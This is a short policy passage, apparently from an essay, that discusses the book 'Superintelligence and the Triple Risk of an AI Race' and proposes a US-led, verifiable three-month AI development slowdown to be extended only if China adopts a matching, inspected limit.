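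*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries. The same approach seems right for slowing down. Talks with China and rules for American companies can begin at the same time, but the rules will probably take effect first. Congress could, for example, require a three-month slowdown and extend it only if China adopted a similar limit and let inspectors check it. Beijing would then know what it could gain by joining, and American companies would know they wouldn't have to wait indefinitely while China caught up.
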